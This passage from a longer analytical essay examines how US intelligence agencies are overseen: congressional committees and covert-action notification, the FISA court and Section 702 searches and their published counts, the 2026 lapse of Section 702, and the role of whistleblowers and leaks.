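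The removals do less to weaken Glennon's other claim, that Congress, the courts and voters have little control over secret powers. Those powers belong to offices, so a new occupant takes them over without any change in the law. An acting director, for example, can read the office's secrets and help decide who else needs to know them. The evidence therefore supports the view that whoever takes the top posts inherits the full legal authority to use secret powers, though if experienced staff leave, their successors may be worse at using it.

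This makes Bob's warning about remedies important. Giving the President more control over unelected officials makes sense if they are the whole problem, but it could make things worse if presidents are part of it. The Church Committee found examples of both kinds of problem. A President with more control over the CIA might have stopped its mail opening, but officials chosen for their loyalty would be less likely to refuse a request to spy on the President's opponents.

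Congress could resist Pulte's appointment because it was public and because a law the administration wanted was about to expire. If Trump had instead put a loyal official in charge of a compartment that few legislators knew existed, hardly anyone in Congress would have known to resist.

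## Oversight by legislative committees

Since the mid-1970s, Congress has tried to ensure that some members know about secret programmes while they are running. Before that, a few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees watched over the CIA informally and asked for little. Senator Leverett Saltonstall, who sat on both committees, said in 1956 that CIA officials were willing to talk, but that there were things he "would rather not have" known. *A Perspective on Congress's Oversight Function* (Oleszek, 2004) also quotes a congressman whose CIA subcommittee met for two hours a year and "accomplished virtually nothing". Later research suggests that there was somewhat more oversight than these remarks imply.

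The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 barred the government from spending money on a covert action unless the President had reported to Congress why the action was important to national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, Congress passed the amendment because nobody had told members about CIA activities in Chile and Southeast Asia. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977.

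A 1980 law required U.S. intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", but it also let the President limit advance notice of the most sensitive operations to eight congressional leaders. President Carter had just attempted to rescue American hostages in Iran, without success, and had not told the committees. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". After the Iran-Contra affair, Congress gave the CIA an independent inspector general in 1989 and tightened the rules on covert action in 1991.

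### One finding, from signature to briefing

Suppose the President wants to approve the sale of faulty missile parts from the earlier example. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires him first to find in writing that the sale supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must list every agency with a significant role and state whether outsiders, such as a foreign middleman, will help. It cannot approve anything that has already happened or that would violate the Constitution or a statute. In an emergency the President may decide before there is a written finding, but his staff must record the decision at once and produce the finding within 48 hours.

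He then has three ways to tell Congress:

| Route | Who learns before the sale starts | What else the President must do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notice | Both intelligence committees | Report any significant change in the operation |
| Restricted notice | Eight leaders, plus any other congressional leaders he chooses | Give written reasons, and tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and what it concerns in general terms |
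| No advance notice | Nobody in Congress | Inform both committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay |

The Gang of Eight consists of the top member from each party on each intelligence committee and the two party leaders in each chamber. The President may limit notice to these eight only in "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests". He must reconsider the restriction after 180 days, but he can keep it by sending the eight a new statement of reasons, and the law does not limit how often he may do this.

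In 2010, Congress added the duty to tell the other committee members. This duty turns what could have been a deep secret into a shallow one, at least for those members. The third route leaves more room for evasion because, as Gibson (2017) points out in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight*, the executive branch's own lawyers decide what "timely" means.

### What a briefed member can do

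If the President tells only the eight members of Congress, each of them must judge the missile plan from the agency's description. Jane Harman, a House member who had received such briefings, complained in 2006 that members "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel", or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. Congressional researchers concluded in 2009 that apparently no statute forbids the committees' leaders to share what they learn with their own members, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*. The ban is mostly a convention, and leaders have sometimes told their full committees about secret intelligence collection after a restricted briefing.

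None of the eight can veto the sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* explains that the 1980 law expressly denied Congress the power to approve or reject individual operations. Members can object to the President in person, and they have some control over funding. The CIA usually pays for a new operation from a reserve fund, which it can use without asking Congress, but it generally has to ask Congress to refill the fund each year. To cut off the missile sale, the eight would have to persuade the two committees to refuse to refill the fund, which would mean telling the committees about the sale.

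Supporters of restricted notice say it protects dangerous operations while still giving Congress a voice. In 2009, the House committee nevertheless tried to take away the President's power to restrict briefings. The Obama administration threatened a veto, and Congress settled for milder changes in 2010.

### Why members make little use of their access

Most intelligence work reaches the full committees, but members often neglect it. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, which draws on interviews with more than eighty officials, legislators and staff members, the political scientist Amy Zegart largely blames electoral incentives. Few voters care about intelligence, and members can't tell them much about the work. The former CIA director Michael Hayden said that no member "ever gets a bridge built or a road paved" by serving on an intelligence committee.

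Congress's intelligence committees are short of expertise. Iowa's farmers give their senators a reason to learn about agriculture, but no state has a comparable interest in espionage. Only 2 of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008 had ever worked in an intelligence agency. The House limited service on its intelligence committee to four terms, and the Senate had an eight-year limit until 2005. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, said that learning the basics took half of that time. From 1975 to 2008, 15 percent of the Senate committee's members served for ten years or more, compared with 30 percent on the Armed Services Committee.

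Defenders of term limits say the limits stop the agencies from winning over their overseers. Zegart replies that Congress has never applied this reasoning to the armed services committees, which face the same danger. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does not show that the danger is small.

Staff could make up for members' inexperience, but the Senate committee had only 34 staff members in 2007, down from 40 three decades earlier. Members have to read classified papers in a secure room, and one staff member estimated that fewer than half of them did so. Zegart also found that the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings in 2005, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Hearing counts are a rough measure of oversight since, as she notes, an official may drop a bad idea just to avoid a possible hearing.

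If Zegart is right, ending secrecy between the agencies and Congress would help less than one might expect. If an agency discovered a middleman selling missile parts, for example, the committee would hear about it at once, but someone would still have to know enough to ask where else he sells them.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for a legislature to oversee an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators regularly inspect some of the agency's work for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, they wait for citizens, companies or interest groups to complain, and then investigate. Fire alarms take little effort from legislators because other people find the problems. If a ministry pays farmers late, for example, the farmers will complain.

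Committees that rely on outsiders to report an agency's problems can learn only about problems those outsiders can see. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, suggests that interest groups may be unable to report some facts, such as how much of a project's cost the agency could have avoided. If the project is covert, they may not know that it exists. For example, if some of the faulty missile parts ended up in a civilian aircraft that crashed, the passengers' families would have no reason to contact the intelligence committee.

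The committees therefore have to look for problems themselves, with few staff. Ross (2018), a former adviser to the Senate's majority leader, calls them "the last line of defense" in *At a Crossroads, Part II* because they get so little help from journalists, lobbyists and watchdog groups. In 2018 they had about as many staff as in 1987, although there were five more intelligence agencies. Compartmentation also divided the staff, so often fewer than ten could examine any one issue. The House committee had a budget of $3.8 million to oversee agencies that spent more than $70 billion.

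### An agency with two overseers

Gailmard's model shows that adding overseers can fail to improve oversight even if they all want the same thing. Two committees can each pay for an audit of an agency's costs, and both learn the result whoever pays. In an invented example, the truth is worth 10 to each committee, an audit costs 12, and the committee that carries it out gains another 4 from good publicity. One of them will do it, because 14 is more than 12. If the agency's work is secret, the publicity might be worth only 1. Each committee would then gain 11 by paying 12, so each leaves the job to the other and nobody audits, even though an audit would be worth 21 to the two committees together.

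Better audits can make discovery less likely. Suppose that an audit costs 2.4, brings no publicity and uncovers the truth 59 percent of the time. A second audit raises the chance of discovery to about 83 percent. That increase is worth slightly more than 2.4 to the committee that pays for it, so both committees audit. If each audit instead works 61 percent of the time, a second one is worth slightly less than 2.4, so only one committee audits and the chance of discovery falls to 61 percent. Gailmard finds that this kind of neglect occurs only at certain costs. If audits are cheap enough, for example, both committees audit.

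An agency can also exploit disagreements among its overseers, an idea that Gibson traces to the political scientist Eugene Lewis. Suppose an agency wants $10 billion for a satellite. The intelligence committee has studied the design's faults and would give it $2 billion, while the appropriations committee, which has not, would give it $6 billion. Congress can cut the budget only if both committees agree. Both would accept a cut to $6 billion, but the appropriations committee would refuse to go lower, so the agency can safely plan on $6 billion.

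The agency can also influence what the appropriators want. If they would offer only $3 billion after hearing about the faults, the agency gains $3 billion by briefing them separately and omitting the faults. A committee overseeing a policy area without secrecy could publish its findings, but the intelligence committee would have to break secrecy rules to do so.

Congress has had a similar dispute over a real satellite. It authorises programmes and funds them in separate steps, and the defence subcommittees of the appropriations committees handle the intelligence money. Zegart writes that the cost of one satellite programme rose from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, while press reports said the satellites could take pictures only by day and in clear weather. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted twice to end the programme, but the appropriators overruled it. Part of the dispute became public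 in 2004, when the committee's vice chairman, John D. Rockefeller IV, objected on the Senate floor. A later vice chairman, Kit Bond, said the Senate appropriators usually spent "about twenty minutes" on the whole intelligence bill.

Gibson concludes that Congress should have fewer committees overseeing intelligence. He quotes Paul Rosenzweig, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, which reportedly answered to 108 committees and subcommittees: "A person with twelve bosses really has none." But Oleszek notes that important matters are less likely to be missed when more committees are looking.

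The commission on the September 11 attacks suggested giving the intelligence committees control of intelligence funding as well. The Senate rejected this by 73 votes to 24, with all but one member of its Appropriations Committee voting against.

### The CIA's search of Senate computers

In 2014 a Senate committee determined to investigate the CIA's interrogation programme came into open conflict with the agency. Its staff had been investigating the programme since 2009. The CIA insisted that they work in a building it had leased in Virginia, on computers it supplied, but agreed to reserve part of the network for them. In 2010 CIA personnel twice removed documents that the agency had already given the committee's staff.

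The staff also found drafts of an internal CIA review. According to Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, the drafts supported some of the findings that the agency disputed in its official reply. The CIA suspected that the staff had obtained them improperly, and its employees searched the staff's part of the network. In January 2014, CIA director John Brennan told Feinstein about the search. The agency's acting general counsel then asked the Justice Department to consider whether the staff had committed a crime.

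In March Feinstein made the dispute public in a Senate speech, saying the search might have violated the constitutional separation of powers. Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked into Senate computers. In July the CIA's inspector general reported that five employees had improperly accessed the staff's files, and that the complaint against the staff was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side, and a review board Brennan had appointed recommended in January 2015 that nobody be punished, partly because the two sides had never clearly agreed who controlled the network.

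The committee had a legal right to the CIA's papers, but it depended on the agency for the room, computers and network. It got an admission because its chair complained publicly and the CIA's independent inspector general contradicted the director.

### What the committees have achieved

Despite the search, the committee finished its study and published a long summary in December 2014. The next year Congress restricted all government interrogators to the methods in the Army's published manual, making permanent a rule President Obama had imposed by executive order in 2009. Ross lists other investigations that took the committees years, including those into the intelligence before the Iraq War and Russia's interference in the 2016 election. These reports established many facts, but they came after the events. The CIA had stopped using the harsh techniques years before the Senate study appeared.

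There is some evidence that committees have influence at an earlier stage. A former deputy staff director of the Senate committee writes in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress* that when the committees express strong reservations about a covert action, the executive almost always drops it or changes it greatly. The essay gives no count, and outsiders cannot make one, but the writer was in a good position to know. Committees have also stopped spending on some programmes. A staff member told Zegart in 2009 that the Senate had objected to three satellite programmes in five years and that two of them had ended, though they had lasted "longer than they should have".

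The same former official thinks the committee worked best in the late 1980s, when its leaders avoided party politics and hired staff with experience in the agencies. The essay suggests that a committee like that would probably have uncovered the plot behind the September 11 attacks. This is hard to believe, because about thirty people were overseeing agencies with tens of thousands of employees.

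### Notice to Congress in 2025 and 2026

The latest amendment to the covert-action rules listed in the U.S. Code, from 2023, replaced a single word. The way the administration tells Congress about military operations has changed more. In June 2025, according to PolitiFact, the Trump administration told Republicans, but not Democrats, that it was about to strike Iran's nuclear facilities. The Gang of Eight has four members from each party, so briefing only the president's party leaves out the members most likely to object.

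In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The White House briefed some congressional leaders only after the operation had begun. "Congress has a tendency to leak," Trump said (Michigan Public, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that advance notice would have endangered the mission, which depended on conditions that could arise at any moment. Scripps News' *Democrats slam Trump for not notifying Congress before Maduro raid* contrasts this with the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, when the Obama administration briefed the Gang of Eight on the events leading up to it. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Bennet (2026), senators suggested that some agencies might have broken their legal duty to inform Congress about planning for regime change.

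The covert-action law may not have covered the raid, because it exempts traditional military and law enforcement activities, and the administration called the raid a law enforcement operation with military support. The exemption was a concern well before 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) notes that the armed forces do not usually give Congress advance notice of sensitive activities that support a larger operation. Members of Congress had earlier complained that the military described too much of its secret work as preparation for future operations, which kept that work away from the intelligence committees.

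Rubio promised to seek authorisation before any major military operation in Venezuela, "circumstances permitting", according to the House Republican Policy Committee. CBS News' *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers* (2026) reports that in July 2026, after a ceasefire with Iran collapsed, Trump formally notified Congress only in the week after the fighting had resumed. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally gives a President 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not authorised. IANS's *Trump’s Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026) reports that senators from both parties asked whether the administration was evading this limit by restarting the count.

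None of this shows whether the administration also gave less notice of covert actions, because those notices are secret. With open warfare, members at least know what to ask for. In June 2026, for example, senators tried to block Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon gave them its investigation of a strike on an Iranian elementary school. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) reported more than 165 deaths.

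## Secret courts, expiring laws and published counts

A court can forbid a secret operation that a congressional committee could only object to. Presidents had long claimed the power to decide alone whether to wiretap people in the United States for intelligence purposes. In 1978, after the Church Committee had exposed decades of warrantless surveillance, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The act set up the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, and the government now generally needs its approval for such wiretaps.

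The court began with seven federal district judges on nonrenewable seven-year terms, according to the Federal Judicial Center. It now has eleven. The Chief Justice chooses them, and a separate panel of three judges hears appeals.

### A hearing with one side

Suppose the FBI suspects an American broker of buying missile parts for a hostile state and wants to tap his telephone. An official swears to the facts, the Attorney General approves the application, and a government lawyer takes it to a judge. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the broker is an agent of a foreign power and that he uses this telephone. The broker does not know about the hearing, and nobody represents him there.

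Judges also approve ordinary search warrants after hearing only from the police. But the police usually have to tell the person they searched, who can challenge the warrant if the case comes to trial. The broker will probably learn of the tap only if prosecutors use it against him. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that the government had 606 targets under individual orders in 2025. The government notified defendants in six criminal proceedings that it meant to use FISA information.

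A judge who hears only one side depends on that side's honesty. In 2016 and 2017, four judges in turn approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. In 2024 Congress required applicants to certify that they had included any evidence in the target's favour. It also generally required the same judge to handle every extension of an order against an American.

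The court sometimes refuses requests. In January 2025 it turned down an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique because the FBI had not shown that a foreign power or its agent was using each place or account the FBI wanted to monitor.

### Approving rules instead of targets

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets the government target foreigners whom it reasonably believes to be abroad, and order American communications companies to help, without asking a judge about each person. Once a year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court "certifications" that describe the kinds of intelligence they want. They attach rules for choosing targets and for keeping, sharing and searching what the agencies collect. The judge reviews the rules and how well the agencies have followed them.

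The number of targets rose from 291,824 in 2024 to 349,823 in 2025. The government says that more than 60 percent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on this collection (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

The NSA may not target Americans under the programme, but many of its targets write to Americans. Suppose the hostile state's purchasing officer lives abroad and emails a machine shop in Ohio. The NSA can target him without an individual order, and it then also gets the shop owner's replies. Officials call this incidental collection, but it is a foreseeable result of the programme because targets' conversations include other people.

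An FBI analyst can later search the collected messages for the shop owner's email address. The FBI would need an individual court order to target the owner directly, but not to run this search, so critics call it a "backdoor search". Defenders answer that the government already holds the messages lawfully, and that a search may reveal that the owner is a victim whom the FBI should warn.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) sets out three conditions that the analyst must satisfy. She must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts that make it reasonably likely she will find some, and design the search so that it does not bring up other material unnecessarily. FBI staff must also opt in to searching Section 702 data, a rule the FBI had already adopted when Congress wrote it into law in 2024. To search for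 an American's name or address, they must write down their reasons and, except in emergencies, get a supervisor or lawyer to approve the search first.

### Outside advisers and secret law

In 2015, after Edward Snowden's leaks, Congress arranged for the court to hear from outside advisers in cases that raise new or significant legal questions. An adviser, called an *amicus curiae*, may argue for privacy or explain a technology. According to ODNI, before a ruling in September 2024 the advisers and the government each submitted arguments on whether the NSA's rules for vetting foreign travellers satisfied the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches.

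The advisers make the hearing less one-sided, but they must argue from precedents that the court has often made in secret. The government proposes a reading of the statute in a classified filing, a judge accepts it in a classified opinion, and later judges rely on that opinion. The published words of the statute stay the same while their legal meaning changes. The law professor Oona Hathaway and other critics call the result secret law, because it settles what the government may do to people who cannot read it. The telephone records programme rested on such a reading, under which the records of nearly everyone's calls were "relevant" to terrorism investigations.

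A more recent case arose after Congress extended the definition of foreign intelligence in 2024 to cover international trade in drugs that cause overdose deaths. The advisers told the court what they thought the new words ordinarily meant. In February 2025 the court accepted a broad reading, under which information "need only bear on" the country's ability to protect itself against the trade. Most of the court's reasoning is public, but the government blacked out parts of the definitions of "international production" and "international financing", so outsiders cannot tell everything those terms cover.

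In the same ruling, the court refused to approve the drug programme. Information about an American counts as foreign intelligence only if it is *necessary* to protect the country, and the rules for searches omitted this requirement. The government rewrote the rules, and the court approved the programme in April. A month earlier, the advisers had conceded that the procedures for the older programmes were constitutional under the court's previous decisions.

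The digital rights group EFF (2023) contrasts the secret surveillance court's approach to searches for Americans with an open court's ruling in *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a terrorism case in which agents had read a US resident's emails. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that such a search needs its own justification under the Fourth Amendment, whereas the surveillance court asks whether the programme as a whole is reasonable. In a decision made public in January 2025, a trial judge ruled that the searches in Hasbajrami's case had been unconstitutional, but she did not suppress the evidence. Hasbajrami could challenge the searches because prosecutors had eventually told him about the surveillance.

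There are good reasons to hide some of what the court writes, since an opinion may name a target or describe a technique that stops working once people know about it. The government can black out such passages and publish the legal reasoning, as it did with the January 2025 refusal. In 2015 Congress told the government to review the court's significant opinions for release. But EFF lost a lawsuit over six of them, in which the government argued that disclosing even one word would endanger national security.

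### What reviewers found in the FBI's searches

The court's most serious findings about Section 702 concern the FBI. In an October 2018 opinion published by The Intercept, it ruled that the FBI's search rules, as its staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The violations continued, and AP's *Court says FBI broke rules when scouring foreign intelligence for information* (2023) describes thousands of improper searches, including some for people connected with the 2020 racial justice protests and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants a warrant requirement, adds members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign in *FISA Section 702* (2026). The FBI said the violations AP described came before corrections it began in the summer of 2021.

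These searches resemble the political surveillance the Church Committee uncovered, but this time officials found them in the ordinary course of their work. Lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division check FBI searches and report violations to the court, which summarises the results in its opinions:

| Opinion | Share of reviewed searches that broke the standard |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 1.8% |
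| April 2024 | 4.2% |
| September 2024 | 1.1% |
| March 2025 | 0.9% (171 of 19,364) |

A separate review, carried out under the 2024 law, examined 4,732 searches for Americans and found 31 violations, or 0.66 percent. The court concluded that the FBI "seems to be improving". That conclusion is fair, though the violation rate has not fallen steadily and the lawyers did not review the same offices each time. One office accounted for 46 of the 171 violations in the latest group, from only 396 searches.

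### Why the count fell by 95 percent

The government also publishes how many times the FBI searches Section 702 data for information about Americans. The FBI's reporting year runs from December to November.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

The count had already halved before Congress passed the 2024 law, so the law can't account for all of the decline. It mostly made permanent the requirements the FBI had already introduced for its staff. It also added penalties and requires the Justice Department to audit, within 180 days, every FBI search for an American. ODNI attributes the low recent totals largely to technical and policy controls and to "individual caution" among staff.

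Most of the searches that the FBI stopped making must have been ones the reviewers would have accepted. Reviewers had found fault with fewer than one search in twenty, so stopping only the improper ones should have reduced the total by a few percent, but it fell by 95 percent in two years. Although the reviewers' samples do not match the published totals exactly, that cannot explain so large a difference. Some of the lost searches may have been of little value, and others may have been useful searches that an analyst decided were not worth the paperwork or the risk of discipline. The published figures cannot show how many there were of each.

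The increase in 2025 is also hard to interpret. ODNI calls it slight, but it is about a third. Searches for evidence that prosecutors must give defendants rose from 113 to 1,081. If the total includes these searches, their growth accounts for about half the increase, and it has little to do with how eager the FBI is to look for Americans.

Changes in counting are another possible cause. ODNI maintains that its counting method does not change, but the method counts only what the FBI's systems record as a search for an American, and staff sometimes record this wrongly. A quarterly report in December 2024 listed 2,275 such searches, along with 56 that staff had wrongly marked as not involving an American and 261 with the opposite mistake, 113 of which were deliberate entries for testing. These errors would make the published total slightly too high. However, the FBI also had another way of searching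 that the count did not include.

### The searches nobody logged

In August 2024 Justice Department lawyers learned of a filter in an FBI system. The filter let a user choose a case file and see a list of everyone who had been in contact with its targets, with the number of times each person appeared. The user could then pick a name and read that person's messages. This looked like sorting results already on the screen, but in September the court ordered the government to find out whether it was a search.

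The Justice Department reported in February 2025 that using the filter counted as a search, because each time a user picked a name, the system ran a new search of the raw data with that person's account as the search term. The FBI switched the filter off. But the department's lawyers had no historical data to show whether the searches had followed the rules, and the Brennan Center points out that nobody had counted them, recorded the reasons for them or obtained approval.

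The Brennan Center concludes that the true total for 2024 is unknown and probably unknowable, and that the low error rates cannot be taken at face value. Both conclusions are sound, because reviewers can check only the searches they know about. The fall in the count may still have been real. The filter showed only people who had been in contact with targets in a chosen case, many of whom would have been foreigners, and nobody has shown that staff used it to avoid the new rules.

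The episode also shows that outside review can work. Officials from another part of the government found the filter, a judge pressed for an answer, and the FBI gave up the tool within about seven months. In this respect the court did better than the overseers of the 1960s, who did not know what to ask for. But the court relies on the executive branch to investigate itself. The same March 2025 opinion dealt with an NSA system for which the court had found an earlier government response "insufficient". It also described automatic markings that may have led the FBI to keep some Section 702 data too long. The FBI could not say how much, because it could not tell which markings its software had made.

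There is reasonable evidence that specific rules, checked by people outside the FBI, changed what its staff did. The evidence for how much staff behavior changed is weaker, because the public has only the totals the agencies report, and most of the reviewers who test those totals belong to the same executive branch.

### An expiry date and its exceptions

The Church Committee found programmes that ran for decades because nobody ever had to renew them. Congress gave Section 702 a sunset clause, a provision that ends a legal power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then need a majority to keep the law, whereas critics would need one to repeal an ordinary law, so critics can demand changes in return for their votes. One such renewal, in 2024, limited FBI searches and extended the law for only two years.

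Congress moved the next deadline from April to June 2026 and then failed to agree on another extension, partly because Trump chose William Pulte as acting Director of National Intelligence. Section 702 expired on 12 June. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the repeal was automatic and removed the whole part of FISA that contained the section.

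The agencies kept collecting because a transition clause keeps any existing order in force until it expires, and the court had approved another year of surveillance in March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the last day of that surveillance as 17 March 2027. Companies must still obey the government's directives, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. When an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008, the court ruled that it could still enforce directives issued under it.

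The transition clause weakens the sunset, because the government can obtain a fresh approval shortly before the law expires and continue surveillance for most of another year. It may also make the sunset more useful to legislators. If surveillance had stopped at midnight on 12 June, many of them would have feared blame for the next attack and voted for almost any extension. Because it could continue for another nine months, they could hold out for changes.

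Unless Congress passes a new law, from March the government will generally need an individual order for each target whose communications it now collects under Section 702. It has almost 350,000 such targets, nearly 600 times as many as it had under individual orders in 2025, and many of them may not qualify as agents of a foreign power. The President might try to act without Congress. Six days before the law expired, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap.

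### A vote without the ruling

The March 2026 approval came with an opinion that the public has not seen. According to press reports, the judge objected to filters like the one the FBI had switched off, and found them at the NSA and the CIA as well. If the reports are right, the 2025 totals for all three agencies are also incomplete. The judge still approved another year of surveillance.

The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, one from each party, asked for the opinion's release within 15 days to inform the debate on renewal. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the programme, wanted to write a release requirement into the short extension. Tom Cotton, the committee's chairman, had signed the request, but he objected to Wyden's proposal, according to The American Prospect (2026).

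The 2024 law had set a deadline of 180 days for reviewing significant opinions for release. It seems to have worked at first:

| Opinion or order | Public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018, on FBI searches | October 2019 | About a year |
| September 2021, on FBI violations | July 2023 | Over 22 months |
| 20 February 2025, on drug intelligence | 19 August 2025 | 180 days |
| 18 March 2025, yearly approval | 12 September 2025 | 178 days |
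| 17 March 2026, yearly approval | None by late October 2026 | Over 7 months |

The government released both 2025 opinions on time, one on the last day allowed and one two days early. It then missed the 13 September deadline for the 2026 opinion, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026). Jay Clayton, by then Director of National Intelligence, was responsible for the release. In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law and demanded the names of the officials responsible by 6 November, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), which relays a report in *WIRED*. The opinion is at least a shallow secret, because the press reported that it existed and senators therefore knew what to demand.

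The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, want to renew Section 702 before then. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which would make the renewal harder to vote against. Wyden opposes any renewal without major reforms, such as a warrant requirement, and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to achieving them. If Congress renews the law in December, it will give up its leverage to demand reforms three months before the collection has to stop, and possibly before the public can read what the judge found.

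## Leaks and whistleblowers

The public knows about the judge's reported objections of March 2026 only from the press, so someone familiar with the classified opinion probably talked to a reporter. Insiders have often exposed what committees and courts missed or accepted. Seymour Hersh drew on inside sources for the 1974 story that helped bring about the Church Committee, and Congress gave the surveillance court its outside advisers only after Edward Snowden's leaks.

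Insiders already know the secret, so they do not have to guess what to ask for or rely on the agency's summary. This makes them almost the only people who can set off a "fire alarm" about covert work. The political theorist Rahul Sagar points out in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that the legislators and judges who are supposed to check the executive lack the relevant information and cannot easily tell how much harm a disclosure would do.

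Going public can also work after internal complaints have failed. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) describes how Frederic Whitehurst of the FBI's laboratory wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about unsound forensic tests. They ignored him until he exposed the problem in 1998. A later official report found that at least 26 of the laboratory's 28 hair analysts had given misleading testimony.

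Insiders often stay silent. Clerks, company executives and NSA analysts all knew something about SHAMROCK, yet it ran for thirty years before newspapers described it.

### The official route

A whistleblower in the legal sense gives a secret to someone legally allowed to hear it, while a leaker gives it to someone else, usually a journalist. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) describes the official route for American intelligence staff.

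Suppose the engineer in the missile-parts example learns that some of the faulty parts went into a civilian aircraft. She can complain to her agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. If it is, the inspector general passes it to the agency head, who has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or reports it inaccurately, the engineer may approach the committees herself, but she must first notify the agency head through the inspector general and follow the head's instructions for protecting secrets. Either way, the agency head learns of the complaint before Congress does, and the engineer cannot ask a court to review how officials handled it.

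Congress created this route in 1998 without specific protection against reprisals. President Obama issued a directive in October 2012 that barred agencies from punishing employees who used it, and Congress wrote the protections into law in 2014. Contractors were not protected until January 2018. An employee who suffers a reprisal can ask the agency's inspector general, and then a panel of three, to review the case, but Obama's directive required the agency head only to consider their recommendations. The law does not protect anyone who gives classified information to the press, and it does not cover disputes about policy.

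The best-known complaint came in August 2019, when an intelligence employee alleged that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The intelligence community's inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence consulted the White House, whose lawyers said that executive privilege covered much of it. The Justice Department concluded that he did not have to forward it to Congress, partly because the President is not a member of the intelligence community. The inspector general then told the congressional intelligence committees that the complaint existed. This made it a shallow secret, one whose existence they knew of and whose contents they could demand to see. They received it on 25 September, after the administration had released a record of Trump's call with Ukraine's president, and the affair led to Trump's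 first impeachment. In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general the sole authority to decide whether a complaint is urgent.

### Leaks that officials tolerate

The main law against leaking is the Espionage Act of 1917, according to the American Constitution Society (2017). Every modern president has condemned leaks, but *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) points out that prosecutions have been rare. Courts have let the government punish employees who leak, but have given it very little power over journalists who publish what they receive.

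The usual explanation for why few leakers are prosecuted is that they are hard to identify and that a trial could reveal more secrets. Pozen finds this incomplete, because agencies report only a small fraction of leaks to the Justice Department, which seldom uses its strongest tool, a subpoena to the reporter. He argues that senior officials tolerate leaks because they benefit from them. They "plant" some stories themselves, and others are "pleaks", his term for disclosures by officials whose permission to speak is partial or unclear. For instance, unnamed officials talked about the covert drone programme, which let the administration influence opinion without formally acknowledging the strikes. Tolerating unauthorised leaks also helps disguise plants, because if prosecutors pursued every unauthorised leak, readers would know that any unpunished story came from senior officials.

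In *Creaky Leviathan*, Sagar (2013) doubts that officials would tolerate seriously damaging leaks to disguise the stories they plant. Experienced observers can often identify a plant by asking who gains from it, and several attributed the drone stories to the White House. He thinks officials are mostly unable to stop unauthorised leaks. Routine subpoenas would drive leakers to foreign publishers, lie detectors are unreliable, and politicians who pursue reporters suffer politically. After the Associated Press published details of an al-Qaeda bomb plot in 2012, against the White House's wishes, the Justice Department obtained the agency's telephone records. The newspaper industry's association condemned the department and did not criticise the story.

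Pozen's account seems stronger for plants and pleaks, and Sagar's for leaks by junior staff. Pozen concedes that the informal penalties senior officials use on one another have little effect on lower ranks. The difference matters for accountability because leaders use planted stories to tell the public what they want it to hear, and only disclosures they did not want can check them. The large number of secrets in the newspapers is therefore a poor measure of how well leaks control an agency.

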